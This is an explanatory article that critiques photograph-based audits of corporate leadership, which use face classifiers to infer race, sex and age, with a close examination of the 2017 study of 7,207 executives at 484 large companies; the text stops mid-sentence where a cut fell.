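# Inferring race, sex and age from face photographs to audit corporate leadership

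## What a photograph-based audit of company leaders sets out to measure

A photograph-based audit of corporate leadership estimates the race, sex and age of a company's executives and directors from their portraits. A researcher collects the portraits, mostly from company websites, and runs them through a face classifier. This program assigns each face a category such as "female" or "Black", or gives it an age, but does not identify the person. The researcher then adds up the labels for each company and compares the totals with the make-up of a wider population. Chekanov, Mamoshina and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating race and sex diversity in the world's largest companies*, did this with 7,207 photographs of leaders at 484 companies.

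Photograph-based audits are useful because companies often don't publish demographic figures for their leaders. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has required larger employers to report their staff by sex, race and job category every year. But the agency is not allowed to publish any single company's form, as Olson and Savage (2026) explained in *Federal civil rights agency moves to stop requiring demographic data collection*, and in July 2026 its commissioners voted to scrap the requirement, subject to public comment and a final decision. Outsiders otherwise depend on voluntary disclosure, which is declining. Morrison (2026), in *Data Signal Selective Workforce Disclosure*, reported that 72.5% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, gave racial or ethnic figures for their leadership in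 2024, against 47.6% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only about the first third of that year's reporting season, so it may change.

Photographs are much easier to find. Chekanov and colleagues started with 500 companies and found public photographs of leaders at all but 16, although for many they had to look beyond the company's own site to Google Images and LinkedIn.

An auditor who only wants to measure the sex of American board members hardly needs a classifier. *2026 State of Board Leadership* (50/50 Women on Boards, 2026) reports that women hold 29.2% of board seats at the roughly 3,000 US companies in the Russell 3000 index, based on a count from a commercial database of directors. Photographs are more useful for measuring race, and in countries without such a database.

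### The five steps

Every audit of this kind is a chain, and it runs in this order:

1. List the leaders. Somebody has to decide who counts: the board, the executive team, or both.
2. Find a photograph of each person on the list.
3. Run each photograph through the classifier to get a predicted label, meaning the race, sex or age that the program assigns to that picture.
4. Turn the labels into a share for the company ("17% female") or a score. The 2017 study computed a diversity index, a number from 0 to 1, for each of race, sex and age.
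5. Compare the result with a benchmark, the population whose make-up the company's leadership ought, on some view, to resemble.

Any one of these steps can fail even if the other four succeed. Suppose a company has twelve leaders, three of them women. If the website still lists a man who left last month and omits the woman who replaced him, the audit is wrong before any photograph is classified. If an image search returns a different person with the same name, the audit is wrong even if the classifier labels that stranger correctly. If the classifier labels one of the three women "male", the company's share of women drops from 25% to 17%. At the fourth step, a formula that scores equal numbers of each race highest will lower a company's score for operating in a country where nearly everyone belongs to one race. Finally, a benchmark drawn from the whole national workforce may suit a supermarket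 chain but not a mining company with sites on four continents.

A better classifier corrects errors only in the third step. This is easy to forget because the classifier is the new and interesting part, and most published testing concerns it.

### What the labels refer to

"Race" can mean several things in such an audit. Self-identified race is the race or ethnicity a person reports. Perceived race is the race others assign to them on sight. The predicted label is the classifier's output for one photograph, which may differ from either. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) makes finer distinctions between the race people select on a form, their private sense of identity, the race they believe others take them to be, and physical markers such as skin colour.

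Many researchers train classifiers on FairFace, a public collection of face images. According to the same paper, the race labels in FairFace came from human annotators who looked at the pictures, not from the people in them. A program trained on those labels learns to reproduce the annotators' guesses, so even a flawless one would return perceived race. Finding out how closely perceived race matches self-identified race requires studying people, and improving the classifier can't answer that question.

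Self-reports are still the usual standard because they are the person's own answer and what most official forms record. They are not definitive, however. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian collection of politicians' faces taken from public videos, uses the race each politician declared in official records, and its creators caution that electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare. A mismatch between a predicted label and a self-report is therefore a disagreement between two social classifications, neither of which measures biology.

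Inferred labels may also describe a group well without being reliable for each person in it. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, a 2025 study of computer science faculty, combined labels from people's appearance with labels from their names and tuned the combination to match survey self-reports as closely as possible. (Names are the main alternative to faces. A common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates a person's race from surname and address.) Even then, the researchers asked readers to treat the labels as describing the population, not how any individual identifies. That restriction may be acceptable when an audit reports one total for thousands of executives, but it is a much bigger problem when the audit scores a board of twelve.

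Sex raises a similar difficulty, because a company's records usually hold what the employee reported, whereas a photograph shows only appearance. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which describes the automatic labelling of people in a very large image collection, states that a picture can support a judgement of perceived gender, but that this judgement does not establish the person's self-identified gender or biological sex. A classifier that can choose only "female" or "male" will also mislabel every non-binary executive.

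A date of birth fixes a person's actual age, but the classifier estimates apparent age, or how old the person looks in the picture. Suppose a director is 63, but the official portrait is eight years old and the photographer smoothed out the wrinkles. The classifier may correctly estimate the director's apparent age as 50.

### How to say whether a label is any good

Suppose a researcher has labels for 1,000 leaders and also knows how each of them identifies. The numbers here are invented.

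| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Men | 40 | 760 | 800 |

If a classifier correctly labels 180 of 200 women and 760 of 800 men, its accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. Sensitivity is the share of people in a group whom the classifier places in it, which for women is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people outside the group whom the classifier leaves outside it, which here is 760 of the 800 men, or 95%.

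A program can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 4 in every 100 leaders are Black, a classifier that never returns the label "Black" is right about the other 96, so its accuracy is 96% even though its sensitivity for Black leaders is zero. An audit of leadership is mostly about groups that are small at the top, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how well the classifier identifies them.

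Two more terms come from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought them into the study of algorithms. Reliability is whether repeated measurement gives the same label. Testing it requires two different photographs of one person, since a program will normally give the same answer for the same file. *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), a study of fashion models that relied on a FairFace classifier, suggests addressing unstable labels by classifying several pictures of each model and using the majority label.

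A label is valid if it measures what it is used to measure, and majority voting does not improve validity. If a director identifies as Hispanic but the program labels her "White" in all ten of her available photographs, the label is perfectly reliable. It may also be valid as a record of how strangers perceive her, but it is wrong as a measure of her self-identified ethnicity.

The same label can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which summarises Jacobs and Wallach's framework, treats validity as a matter of degree and breaks it into components, two of which bear directly on face audits. Convergent validity is the extent to which a measurement agrees with other measurements of the same thing. A face audit can check this by comparing predicted labels with self-reports or records. Content validity is the extent to which a measurement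 covers everything relevant in the concept. The race score in the 2017 study has a content problem because it has categories only for Asian, Black and White people. Greater accuracy within those categories would not fix this, since Hispanic directors would still have no category.

### Three different claims

People discussing these audits tend to confuse three statements. "Few women lead this firm" is a count. "Women are under-represented in this firm's leadership" compares that count with a benchmark. "This firm discriminates against women" is a claim that the firm treated women worse because they were women.

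The first needs only a correct list and correct labels. The second depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, as the official American figures that Olson and Savage report illustrate. In 2023 women made up nearly half the workforce at the companies the EEOC surveyed but held 34.5% of executive and senior management posts, so they were under-represented relative to that workforce. When women are split by race and compared with the same benchmark, White and Asian women were not under-represented in senior roles, while Black and Hispanic women were, sharply. Comparing executives with, say, people who have twenty years' experience in the industry would give different answers again, and would not obviously be wrong.

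The third claim does not follow from the chain. A head count on a given day reflects appointments made over many years, some by people who have since left. On Russell 3000 boards, according to 50/50 Women on Boards, men hold 88.9% of the seats whose occupants have served 15 years or more. Those seats lower today's share of women however the current board behaves. The group also reports that women received 22.7% of new appointments in the year to June 2026, less than their share of existing seats. A count of faces on the website would miss that difference. Even the appointment figures do not show who applied, who was qualified or who turned the job down.

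A low count can justify examining a company's hiring and promotion records. Chekanov and colleagues went further. They used the percentage of Black executives as their main measure of racial discrimination, and suggested that a company scoring zero on any of the three indices could be classed as "biased".

### The case for the method

Proponents of photograph-based audits have a serious argument, mostly about coverage. Chekanov and colleagues worked across 38 countries, where official figures come in different forms, use different racial categories and, in some places, don't exist. A classifier applies the same rule to every face in every country. It is also fast, so auditors can repeat the exercise whenever boards change. Its biggest attraction may be that auditors need nobody's permission, since companies with something to hide are the least likely to fill in a voluntary survey. Chekanov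 and colleagues looked forward to real-time reports, free of the "human factor", for anyone with a stake in a company.

Researchers in other fields have used classifiers for much the same reason. The fashion study had self-reported gender for 64.3% of its records from 2000 to 2024 and self-reported ethnicity for 66.2%, and the classifier could be used to label the rest.

An interviewer who rejects a candidate because of her race is generally acting on the race he perceives. If the audit aims to detect that kind of treatment, perceived race might be the better variable, and the classifier's dependence on annotators' impressions could be an advantage. This is true only if the classifier reproduces human perception well for the groups in question.

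Applying the same rule to every firm does not make the results correct. A program that does badly on one group will make the same mistake at every company where that group is common, and in the resulting ranking those errors will look like differences between the companies. Leaders' portraits are also often retouched or out of date. The program sorts people into a few categories that someone else chose. The people in the pictures never agreed to this, and a public label that contradicts a person's identity can hurt them. Because the audit is independent of the company, nobody there checks the result. Chekanov and colleagues acknowledged that for most companies no human had cross-checked the program's output, and that the errors might be substantial.

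### From a beauty contest to an audit

The 2017 study grew out of an embarrassing result in Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest run in 2016 by Youth Laboratories, a company with bases in Russia and Hong Kong. Algorithms judged selfies on facial symmetry, wrinkles and how old the entrants looked for their age. Skin colour was not a criterion, but nearly all of the 44 winners were white. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) reported that six winners were Asian and only one had visibly dark skin.

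The organisers blamed their data. Konstantin Kiselev, chief technology officer of Youth Laboratories, told Motherboard that the database used for the wrinkle estimates held far more white faces than Indian ones. Alex Zhavoronkov, Beauty.AI's chief science officer, said the algorithms sometimes rejected selfies of dark-skinned people when the light was too dim.

Kiselev also said that about 75% of the entrants were white Europeans. Winners drawn at random from such a pool would include about 33 white people out of 44, and the contest produced 37 or 38. That excess of four or five winners is compatible with a biased algorithm but is weak evidence for one, even though the list looks extraordinary compared with the world's population. Kiselev's and Zhavoronkov's remarks about the data and the discarded selfies are better evidence than the list of winners.

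Members of the same circle then started a project called Diversity.AI. The 2017 study lists Chekanov's affiliation as the "Diversity AI Group" at Youth Laboratories and Zhavoronkov as one of two corresponding authors. Chekanov and colleagues begin by applying the contest's problem to business, asking whether a program trained to predict success from pictures of people who already run large companies would learn to treat being white and male as signs of success. To find out, they assembled such a set of pictures, counted who was in it, and then used those counts to score the companies.

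## The 2017 study of 7,207 executives at the largest companies

Chekanov and colleagues used the first 500 companies on the 2016 Forbes Global 2000, a yearly ranking of the world's largest public companies. The latest version of their collection, dated 20 March 2017, has an average of about 15 people for each of the 484 companies with photographs. It includes both board members and executive managers, and each company's figures combine the two groups.

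Most of the companies with no public photographs were Asian. The researchers judged that they still had enough Asian companies for the gap to matter little, which seems right with only 16 companies missing. Pictures of the wrong person are a bigger worry. The team checked the pictures they found through Google Images by hand but warned that mismatches might remain.

Of the 7,207 executives, 21.2% were predicted to be female. The predicted race was White for 79.7% (about 5,740 people), Asian for 16.7% (about 1,200) and Black for 3.6% (about 260). The race shares add up to 100% because the classifier had only these three race labels.

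### Three borrowed networks

Chekanov and colleagues used three published neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples) instead of building their own classifiers. They said they wanted to keep the focus on measuring diversity. Anyone can therefore look up how each network did in its original tests, but those tests used other photographs and, in the case of race, tested something else.

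The sex network came from Levi and Hassner (2015), who designed a simple network that could learn from limited data in *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They tested it on Adience, a benchmark collection of face photographs. The age network came from *DEX*, by Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015). Radu Timofte is also an author of the 2017 study. For race, the 2017 study used a face recognition system that Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) had built to tell individuals apart in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*.

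### Women, predicted and actual

The network that inferred sex had a published accuracy of 86.8%, but its accuracy on the leadership photographs was 75.5%. The share of wrong labels nearly doubled, from about 13% to about 25%. Retouching may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Chekanov and colleagues complained that editing and filters made many of the portraits hard for both people and programs to judge.

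Because most corporate leaders are men, a program that labeled everyone male would be as accurate as the network if 24.5% of the leaders were women, and more accurate if fewer were. Unlike that program, the network identifies women, but it also labels many men female.

Chekanov and colleagues clearly show the effect in a table comparing the predicted and actual shares of women at 18 companies, four of which are below.

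| Company | Predicted women (%) | Actual women (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 41 | 27 | +14 |
| eBay | 42 | 25 | +17 |
| Shell | 42 | 26 | +16 |
| H&M | 58 | 58 | 0 |

The predicted share of women was too high at 12 of the 18 companies, equal to the actual share at five and too low at one. Across all 18, it was on average 7.6 points too high. At Citigroup, the actual share was 27% and the predicted share was 41%, so even if the network labelled every woman correctly, it must have labelled about 19% of the men female. The same calculation gives about 22% of the men at Shell and 23% at eBay. These are minimum figures, because for each woman labelled male, another man must have been labelled female to produce the same total.

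The five exact matches could still include labelling errors, because a woman labelled male and a man labelled female cancel out in the company's share. H&M's 58% could be correct even if several of the labels behind it are wrong.

Subtracting 7.6 points from every company in the study would be a mistake, because the four predictions in the table are about two to three times the study's average of 21.2%, and companies that rank high by predicted labels tend to be ones where the classifier overestimated. At companies with few women, the error could be smaller or in the other direction.

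Chekanov and colleagues argued that women are scarce at the top of large companies. At the companies where they could check, the network mostly counted too many women, so the real shortage there was worse than the predicted labels showed. The errors make the ranking of companies unreliable, but they don't undermine the general finding.

A repeat of the study today could use a much more accurate sex classifier. HyperAI, a website that collects benchmark results, lists later models at about 96.5% on the same Adience test. Those models might also lose accuracy on retouched corporate portraits, and the Adience score doesn't measure that loss.

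### An accuracy figure that does not concern race

Chekanov and colleagues quoted an accuracy of 93.2%, plus or minus 0.2, for the race network. That figure comes from a test in which Sun and colleagues combined 25 networks to decide whether two video clips from the YouTube Faces collection showed the same person. The test did not measure accuracy at identifying race, and a system can be excellent at matching faces but poor at identifying race.

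Using such a network to infer race still has some basis, because a network trained only to tell people apart also picks up information about race. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on about 290,000 images of 12,000 people and never taught it racial categories. The network produces a list of 512 numbers for each face. In a separate collection of photographs, they found that some of these numbers were consistently high or low for White, Black or Asian faces. Using only the single best number for each, they could recognise some individuals and some attributes with about 97% accuracy.

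The signal was relatively weak for Indian faces, and Sun and colleagues wrote that Indian people "sometimes look like Asian". A three-way classifier must still give an executive of Indian descent one of its labels, and the lighting or angle of the photograph may affect the result as much as the face does.

An auditor would need the sensitivity and specificity for each race on the executives' own photographs, and 93.2% is neither. Chekanov and colleagues did not compare the race labels with the leaders' self-identified race. In their discussion, they said the margin of error in the sex, age and race data was in some cases above 10%, which they attributed to the small number of leaders at most companies and to uneven photographs. A margin that large is much larger than the 3.6% that the network labelled Black.

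Better figures would have been hard to get in 2017. In June, Fortune (2017) reported on the senior executives of 16 companies in the Fortune 500, its list of large US firms, because only those companies shared their data. Of these executives, 73% were White, 21% Asian, 3% Latino and 2% Black, and nearly 1% belonged to other groups or to more than one. Data from 16 American companies are not enough to confirm or refute a worldwide total, but they give an idea of whom three categories leave out. Latino executives and those in other or multiple groups, who had no category of their own, together outnumbered Black executives by almost two to one.

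The race labels can be partly checked for American boards. Chekanov and colleagues printed a list of 43 companies in the Americas where the network had found no Black leaders. Twenty-nine were listed under the United States, eight under Canada, four under Brazil and two under Mexico. The magazine Black Enterprise compiled a register of Black directors by hand. Its staff read annual reports and proxy statements (the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote) and contacted companies and professional networks (Black Enterprise, 2017). They covered the S&P 500 as it stood on 28 April 2017, less than six weeks after the date of the photographs. Black Enterprise's *Boardroom Power* (2017) reported that 303 of the 500 boards had at least one Black director and 197 had none.

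Cisco and eBay are both on the study's list of 43. The register is consistent with this, since in November Fortune (2017) quoted Black Enterprise's finding that neither company had a Black director. But the study's list also covers executives who don't sit on the board, and the register can't show whether any of those were Black.

MetLife is also on the list of 43, but a Black Enterprise feature on 15 sought-after directors named a Black director on its board. The article doesn't give the director's start date, which could have been after 20 March. If the director was already on the board by then, the audit missed a Black leader at a company it named as having none, either because the team had no photograph or the wrong one, or because the network mislabeled the right one.

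Three companies are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the comparison is still useful because it took little effort. The register covers many of the 29 American companies, and someone could have checked them in an afternoon.

### Executives who look younger than they are

Rothe and colleagues built their age network from one that could already recognise everyday objects. They first trained it on about 260,000 pictures of actors and other well-known people, working out each person's age from the date of birth and the date of the picture. They then trained it on a smaller collection in which at least ten people had guessed the age of each face. The network gives a probability to every age from 0 to 100, and its estimate is the average of those ages, weighted by probability.

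The network's average error was 3.2 years, measured against the age viewers guessed rather than the person's true age. In one of Rothe and colleagues' illustrations, viewers guessed, on average, that a 65-year-old was 51. The collection of guessed ages also covers people between 20 and 40 best and has few pictures of anyone over 65, so it is a poor match for the ages of people in a boardroom. Rothe and colleagues also showed some large errors, including a face that viewers put at 57 and the network at 27.5. They named dark pictures, glasses and old photographs among the causes.

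Chekanov and colleagues looked up some of the executives' actual ages on the websites of Thomson Reuters and Morningstar, two financial data companies. The predicted ages were too low on average, and this error was more common among Asian leaders. The network estimated that some people were under 30, although the youngest executive at any of the companies was 32. The researchers suggested that this happened because the photographs varied in sharpness and some were out of date, and because the network was trained on relatively few Asian faces. Both explanations could be true, but only the training data would explain why the errors were more common among Asian leaders, unless Asian companies also use older pictures.

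The median predicted age was between 50 and 52 at the vast majority of companies, and Chekanov and colleagues saw no clear trend across them. That may not mean much, because a network that predicts middle age for older people will also make an old board seem younger, which could have hidden real differences between companies.

They also printed the age quartiles as 52, 42 and 52, which can't be right because the median can't be lower than the first quartile. Swapping the first two numbers doesn't help. The median and third quartile would then both be 52, so about a quarter of all the leaders would need to have that same predicted age.

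### The three index formulas

After counting the labels, Chekanov and colleagues turned them into three scores for each company. The race index adapts a formula that ecologists use to measure how varied the species in a habitat are. If *a*, *b* and *w* are the shares of leaders labelled Asian, Black and White, then

$$\text{race index} = \frac{1}{3\,(a^2 + b^2 + w^2)} \times s$$

The sum of squares is the chance that two leaders drawn at random (with the first put back before the second draw) have the same label. It is 1 when everyone has the same label and one third when the three groups are equal, so the fraction runs from one third to 1. The last factor, *s*, is meant to be 0 when two of the three groups are empty and 1 otherwise, so that a company with only one race scores 0 instead of one third.

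If a company has ten leaders, all labelled White, the fraction is 1/3, the switch is 0, and the index is 0. If one of them is relabelled as Black, the squares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, the switch is 1, and the index is 1/(3 × 0.82), or about 0.41. Changing one label moves the company about two fifths of the way up the scale. Most of that increase comes from the switch, because the fraction rises only from 0.33 to 0.41.

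| Labels of ten leaders | Race index |
|---|---|
| 10 White | 0 |
| 9 White, 1 Black | 0.41 |
| 8 White, 2 Black | 0.49 |
| 8 White, 1 Black, 1 Asian | 0.51 |
| 5 White, 5 Black | 0.67 |
| 4 White, 3 Black, 3 Asian | 0.98 |

(The switch in the paper contains a slip. It subtracts 1 for every pair of empty groups, but the double sum, read literally, counts the Asian–Black pair twice, once in each order. Ten White leaders would then score minus one third. Chekanov and colleagues state that the scores lie between 0 and 1, so 0 is clearly what they intended.)

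The other two formulas are simpler. With *f* and *m* as the percentages of women and men,

$$\text{sex index} = \frac{\sqrt{f \times m}}{50}$$

A group of ten men scores 0. If one of the ten is a woman, the index is the square root of 10 × 90, which is 30, divided by 50, or 0.6. Two women give 0.8, three give 0.92 and five give 1. The age index uses the same formula with the percentages of people under 60 and people aged 60 or over.

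Labelling errors change these square-root scores most at the bottom of the scale, among the companies an auditor is most likely to accuse. At a company with ten male leaders, labelling one man as female raises the sex index from 0 to 0.6. At Citigroup, the network overcounted women by 14 percentage points, but the index rose only from 0.89 with the actual figures to 0.98 with the predicted ones.

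This weakness is worse in the age index because the age errors run in a known direction. Suppose three of ten leaders are 61, 63 and 66, so the correct score is 0.92. If the network underestimates each of their ages by five or ten years and puts all three under 60, the company's score falls to 0.

### Scores without a population

The three formulas use only the head counts at the company and do not compare its leaders with the population of its home country. Chekanov and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as making that comparison, and they list it as a limitation of the diversity index because a multinational may have most of its staff elsewhere. They did compare some of the companies' percentages with national figures, but this was a separate exercise that does not affect the scores.

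The race index therefore reaches its maximum when a company's leadership is one third Asian, one third Black and one third White in every country, including Japan, South Africa and Norway. Swapping the groups' shares also leaves the score unchanged. In a country that is 90% Black and 10% White, a company with nine Black leaders and one White leader would mirror the population exactly. It would score 0.41, the same as a company with nine White leaders and one Black leader. Nearly everyone would want a measure of racial exclusion to distinguish between those two companies.

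The same is true of sex. A group of nine women and one man scores as low as a group of nine men and one woman. This matters less in practice, because the population is close to half female almost everywhere and an even split is at least a recognisable target.

The problem is that Chekanov and colleagues went on to interpret low variety as bias, not that the ecologists' formula is faulty. An ecologist counting beetles in a wood may want to know how varied they are without assuming how varied they should be. Variety is a legitimate thing to measure in a company too.

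### "Bias-free" and "biased" companies

Chekanov and colleagues proposed calling a company "bias-free" if it had relatively high values on all three indices and "biased" if it had a zero on any of them. Many companies fit neither class. A large group of these did well on sex and age but considerably worse on race, which the researchers took as a sign of more pronounced racial bias.

A zero can arise because all the leaders have the same race label, the same sex label, or ages on the same side of 60. A company whose ten leaders are all in their forties and fifties is therefore "biased" by this rule, even if half of them are women and the three races are represented as equally as possible. The definition of "bias-free" is less precise because it doesn't give a number for "relatively high".

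The classes also conflict with what the researchers wrote about Europe. They found few Black leaders at European companies, noted that most European countries have few Black residents, and reasonably concluded that it was difficult to affirm racial bias there. But a European company with an all-White leadership scores 0 on race, which puts it in the "biased" class regardless of the local population. The researchers also noted that the leaders of some Asian companies all belonged to one ethnic group. Those companies score 0 too, even though their leadership might closely match the population of the surrounding city.

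One mislabelled face can also remove a company from the "biased" class. If the network labels one leader of an all-White company Black, the race index rises from 0 to about 0.4 and the company no longer counts as "biased" on race. Another company with identical leadership stays in the class if the network labels all its leaders correctly.

### The caveats and the conclusions

Chekanov and colleagues acknowledged many of these weaknesses. They called the work a pilot study, claimed no novelty for the methods, and said that future versions should have more accurate classifiers and more racial categories. They also noted the doubtful photographs, the lack of human checks, and how quickly leadership changes. They had highlighted Intel for having no Black leaders in the data collected on 20 March 2017. Nine days later, Intel announced that Aicha S. Evans would become its chief strategy officer,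 which, they wrote, substantially improved the company's diversity index.

The size of the improvement depends on who else was in the collection. At a company with ten White leaders, replacing one with a Black executive raises the race index from 0 to 0.41. At a company with eight White leaders and two Asian leaders, the same change raises it from 0.49 to 0.62. Either way, the audit's statement about Intel was out of date within two weeks, months before the study came out.

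The researchers say in the abstract that they make no claims about individual companies. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which ranks companies by name, lists 43 as having no Black leaders and offers a rule for calling a company biased. The researchers could easily have avoided such claims by publishing only totals by country or industry, where a few wrong labels matter less.

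The study's general conclusions go well beyond what a count of faces can establish. Most companies had a smaller share of women in charge than their countries have in the population, and from this Chekanov and colleagues concluded that sex discrimination is clearly "more or less inherent" in the leadership of large multinationals. The count supports the shortage of women, but it doesn't show that companies caused it by treating women worse, or that the national population is the right comparison.

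The researchers worded their findings on race more cautiously. Black people make up about 13% of the US population, and the researchers acknowledged that many of the American companies had a sizeable proportion of Black leaders. They found no correlation between the share of Black leaders at a company and the share of Black residents in its home state, and they counted more than 30 companies without a single Black leader. They wrote that the continuing racial divide "may be indicative of immense implicit or explicit bias". The "may" is appropriate, but the evidence is still thin for a claim about immense bias, because nobody had tested the race labels against the executives' own answers.

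The paper deserves credit for disclosing most of the reasons to doubt its findings, but it places few of these caveats beside the claims they should soften. The warning that the labels may contain substantial errors comes in a section on limitations, after the paper has sorted companies into "biased" and "bias-free", and the sentence about inherent discrimination has no caveat.

Chekanov and colleagues reported that a young woman who had done much of the work asked them to remove her from the study after a journalist from a media outlet with a low diversity index intimidated her.

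Other coverage was friendlier, but less careful than the paper. Technotrends' *AI in the Boardroom* reported that the share of women on boards was "in every case" below the share of women eligible for work. The study's table shows an exception at H&M, where women held 58% of leadership posts by both the predicted and the actual count.

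## From a company website to a predicted label

Suppose an auditor wants to label Elena Ruiz, the fictional chief financial officer of a large retailer. She is 61, identifies as Hispanic, and doesn't sit on the board. Her portrait on the company's website is nine years old.

### Who is on the list

Ruiz is on the management team but not the board, so an audit of the board alone would miss her. Suppose the board has 12 members, including four women, and the management team has ten, with Ruiz the only woman. The chief executive, a man, belongs to both. Women then make up 33% of the board, 10% of the management team and 24% of the 21 people in the two groups combined. All three figures are correct, but a ranking that used the board for one company and the management team for the next would be meaningless.

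A single definition of corporate leadership is hard to apply everywhere because leadership structures differ between countries. A large German company has a supervisory board that oversees a separate management board, while an American company has a single board, on which the chief executive usually sits. Chekanov and colleagues dealt with this by defining "corporate executive" broadly, to cover more than a dozen kinds of post, including those on supervisory boards, senior management teams and audit committees. Audit committees usually consist of board members, so anyone who saves portraits page by page can easily collect the same person twice. Chekanov and colleagues describe no check for duplicates in their methods section, and their table of 23 companies without women lists Samsung Electronics twice.

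### Missing, old and mistaken photographs

Missing pictures bias a company's figures if they are more common in one group than in another. Let π be the true share of women among the leaders, r₁ the proportion of the women with a usable picture, and r₀ the proportion of the men with one. Then

$$\text{observed share} = \frac{\pi r_1}{\pi r_1 + (1-\pi)\, r_0}$$

If 10 of 100 leaders are women, and the auditor finds pictures of 70% of the women and 90% of the men, the collection has 7 women and 81 men, so women appear to be 8% of the leaders.

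Only the ratio of r₁ to r₀ matters. An auditor who finds photographs of half the women and half the men still gets 10%, apart from chance variation. If the auditor finds photographs of 90% of the women but only 60% of the men, the observed share rises to 14%.

An auditor rarely knows r₁ and r₀ but can always count the leaders without pictures. In the first example there are 12, so women hold between 7% of the posts, if all 12 are men, and 19%, if all 12 are women. Written biographies can narrow this range, because most refer to the person as "he" or "she". They seldom mention race, so the range for race stays wide.

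Often all of a company's pictures are missing. In *Signaling gender diversity through annual report pictures* (2002), Bernardi, Bean and Weippert examined 472 Fortune 500 companies and found board pictures in only 130 of their annual reports. Companies with more women on the board were more likely to include these pictures. In *Minority membership on boards of directors* (2005), the same researchers reported more women and more ethnic minorities on boards whose pictures appeared. An audit limited to reports with board pictures would have overstated the representation of both groups.

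The 2005 article argues that requiring pictures would make boards more diverse. The evidence for this is weak, because a company that already has a diverse board has more reason to show it. Most large companies now put their leaders' portraits online, so the gap between companies with and without pictures may be smaller today, but an auditor should still compare the two groups before dropping companies that lack pictures.

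Ruiz's portrait is nine years old and shows her at 52, so the 2017 age index would probably count her as under 60 by mistake. A LinkedIn picture might be newer, but it might be a badly lit snapshot. Chekanov and colleagues replaced company portraits with other public pictures when the portraits' quality was too low, so lighting and retouching varied between companies for reasons unrelated to the leaders.

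An image search could also return a picture of a different Elena Ruiz. Such mistakes are more likely for people with common names, so they may be more common in some ethnic groups than others. Saving the source and date of each picture would at least let others check for them.

### Faces that companies choose to show

Some researchers collect every face in a company's annual report instead of looking up named leaders. This is easy to automate, but the company chose which faces to include.

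Mookerjee (2022), in *Picturing Diversity*, searched 9,100 annual reports from publicly traded companies for photographs of faces and found none in 57% of them. She excluded those reports and any with exactly one face, which she expected to be the chief executive's. In the remaining 3,102 reports, on average 22% of the faces were female and 13% were Black, Latino or Native American.

Mookerjee asked the people in charge of financial reporting at four companies how they picked the photographs. Three described a careful process in which the chief executive or a direct subordinate approved the result. At the fourth, the design department simply added pictures to the covers. The photographs typically showed employees, and one company sometimes used customers, so counting these faces doesn't measure who runs the company.

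The count also depends on the document. Mookerjee looked at the sustainability reports of 100 of the companies, chosen at random, and found faces in 96 of the reports. These reports had higher percentages of women and of underrepresented minorities than the annual reports did. Companies with diverse faces in one document did not reliably have them in the other. Of the measures she compared, only the number of Black faces correlated significantly between the two kinds of report, and only weakly (0.23).

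Companies with more activist pension funds among their investors tended to show more diverse faces but to have lower ratings for managing and developing their staff, a measure that includes diversity policies. This is consistent with some companies using pictures as a substitute for action, although a correlation can't establish that motive. Gagnon and Mansurov found a similar pattern on the covers of annual reports, where the gender and ethnic diversity of the faces tended towards "PR window-dressing". *Non-Verbal Communication in Financial Reports* (Alves Ferreira, Jeldes Delgado and Ortiz Henriquez, 2026) analysed 2,085 reports from 234 companies in Chile and concluded that companies used visual diversity selectively.

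A study of Canada's 100 largest listed companies, summarised in IR Impact's *IR papers* (2010), found too few women in the photographs. Research presented at the *Equality Diversity Inclusion (EDI) Conference* of RSM, a Dutch business school, reported that women were overrepresented in corporate reports relative to their share of the highest posts. The two findings are compatible because they use different benchmarks, and women can be scarce in these pictures but still more common there than at the top of the company.

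A company has less freedom with a leadership page, since it can't add a woman who isn't on the team, but it still chooses each portrait. The Canadian researchers found that reports tended to portray women as younger than men and as smiling more often. If leadership pages do the same, a classifier will underestimate women's ages more than men's, even if it treats every picture alike.

### From pixels to a label

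Once the auditor has Ruiz's portrait, a program called a face detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Auditors usually discard very small faces at this point because they contain too little detail. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026), for example, dropped any face smaller than 48 by 48 pixels. A thumbnail on a crowded team page could fall below that limit. If detection fails more often for one group, the formula for missing photographs applies again.

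The next step is to crop and align the face. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, rotated and resized their pictures so that the eyes were level and a fixed distance apart. This stops the network from treating a tilted head or a distant camera as a feature of the person. Cropping also removes most of the clothing and background, which a human viewer might use to guess someone's race.

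The cropped picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. A neural network processes the grid in layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into more complex ones. The network's output is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the face. Faces that the network treats as similar have similar lists.

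A final layer turns the embedding into one score for each category, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for category $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the categories are White, Asian and Black, as in the 2017 study, and Ruiz's portrait scores 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Her probabilities are then 55%, 33% and 12%. The program labels her "White", and the audit counts her the same as someone whose probability for "White" is 99%.

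The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the program can't report that a face fits none of the labels. At best, the 55% estimates the chance that the people who labelled the training data would have labelled Ruiz White, not the chance that she identifies as White. This is because training adjusts the network's weights to give higher probabilities to the labels in that data.

The 2017 study's age network also uses softmax, but instead of picking the likeliest age it takes the weighted average:

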